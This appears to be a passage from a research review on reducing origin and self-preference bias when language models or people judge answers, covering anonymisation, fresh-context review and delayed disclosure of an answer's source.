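The most common remedy is to keep the origin from the judge. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to do this when models rank one another's answers:

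1. Remove names and, where possible, formatting and habits of style that could give a model away.
2. Call the answers "Answer 1", "Answer 2" and so on.
3. Shuffle the order separately for each judge, because judges tend to favour certain positions.
4. Keep the list that connects answers to models where the judges can't see it.

Nahar and colleagues provide the best evidence that hiding labels can improve judgement. In their study, people who saw no label were best at telling sound comments from fallacious ones. People who saw an "AI" label did almost as well, so the benefit came mainly from hiding the human labels.

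Labels showing who wrote an answer also affect models that work together. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied debates in which several models exchange answers before settling on one. They report that bias fell when they removed the labels identifying a model's own answers. Models deferred to another model far more often than they clung to their own answer.

Hiding names does much less to reduce self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judge models ranked answers to 200 medical questions, first without names and then with them. They favoured their own models' answers even without names. Showing names weakened this preference slightly, though the change was statistically clear only for Claude Opus. The judges were presumably responding to style or ways of reasoning, which are harder to remove than a name. Rewriting every answer in a neutral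 style might help, but it could also remove differences the judge is supposed to assess.

To reduce the bias from filenames, Popov suggests scrambling everything that accompanies the text and averaging the marks of several models. His results make both ideas plausible, but he did not test either as a remedy. Averaging would not remove a bias that all the judges share, such as the small penalty for AI names on model-written texts.

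### Starting a new conversation

The remedy for a model that reviews its own work is to have a user present the work in a new conversation. In Khullar and colleagues' comparison, this raised the AUROC from 0.89 or 0.92 to 0.99 with the same model and code.

*Cross-Context Review* (2026) also found that a review in a new session beat a repeated review in the old one. The two kinds of review used different languages, though, so the new session may not account for all of the improvement.

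Reviewing in a fresh context takes more compute, because the model has to read the material again. The reviewer may also lack useful information, such as a user's earlier request that explains an odd line of code. A developer can copy that request into the new conversation and leave out the model's explanation of why its solution is right.

### Judging first and learning the origin later

Some evaluators need to know the origin, for instance to decide whether a correct answer is evidence of skill. They could record a verdict on the text alone, then learn the origin and give a second verdict. The difference between the two would show how much the origin mattered. Asking the judges how much it mattered is a poor substitute, as shown by the judges that almost never mentioned the source label.

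None of these experiments tests the whole procedure, but there is some related evidence. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) reports that people who see a model's answer before making their own judgement are more likely to adopt it, even when it is plainly wrong. This is a reason for judges to commit to a view before seeing anything that might sway them. But the people in those studies saw another verdict, and seeing an author's name may affect judges differently.

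The procedure could also fail in the opposite way, because a judge who has committed to a score may refuse to change it even for a good reason. Judge models might be especially prone to this if they give both verdicts in one conversation, given how they rate code they have just written. It would be safer to ask for the second verdict in a new conversation that contains the text, its origin and the first score, with no hint of who gave it.

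The comments with fallacies would make a good test. One group could rate them without labels, a second could see a label from the start, and a third could see it only after giving a first rating. If the third group's final ratings separated sound comments from fallacious ones as well as the first group's did, the delay would have kept the label from making their judgments worse. Adding questions on which a true label does predict the right answer would show whether people could still use the label.
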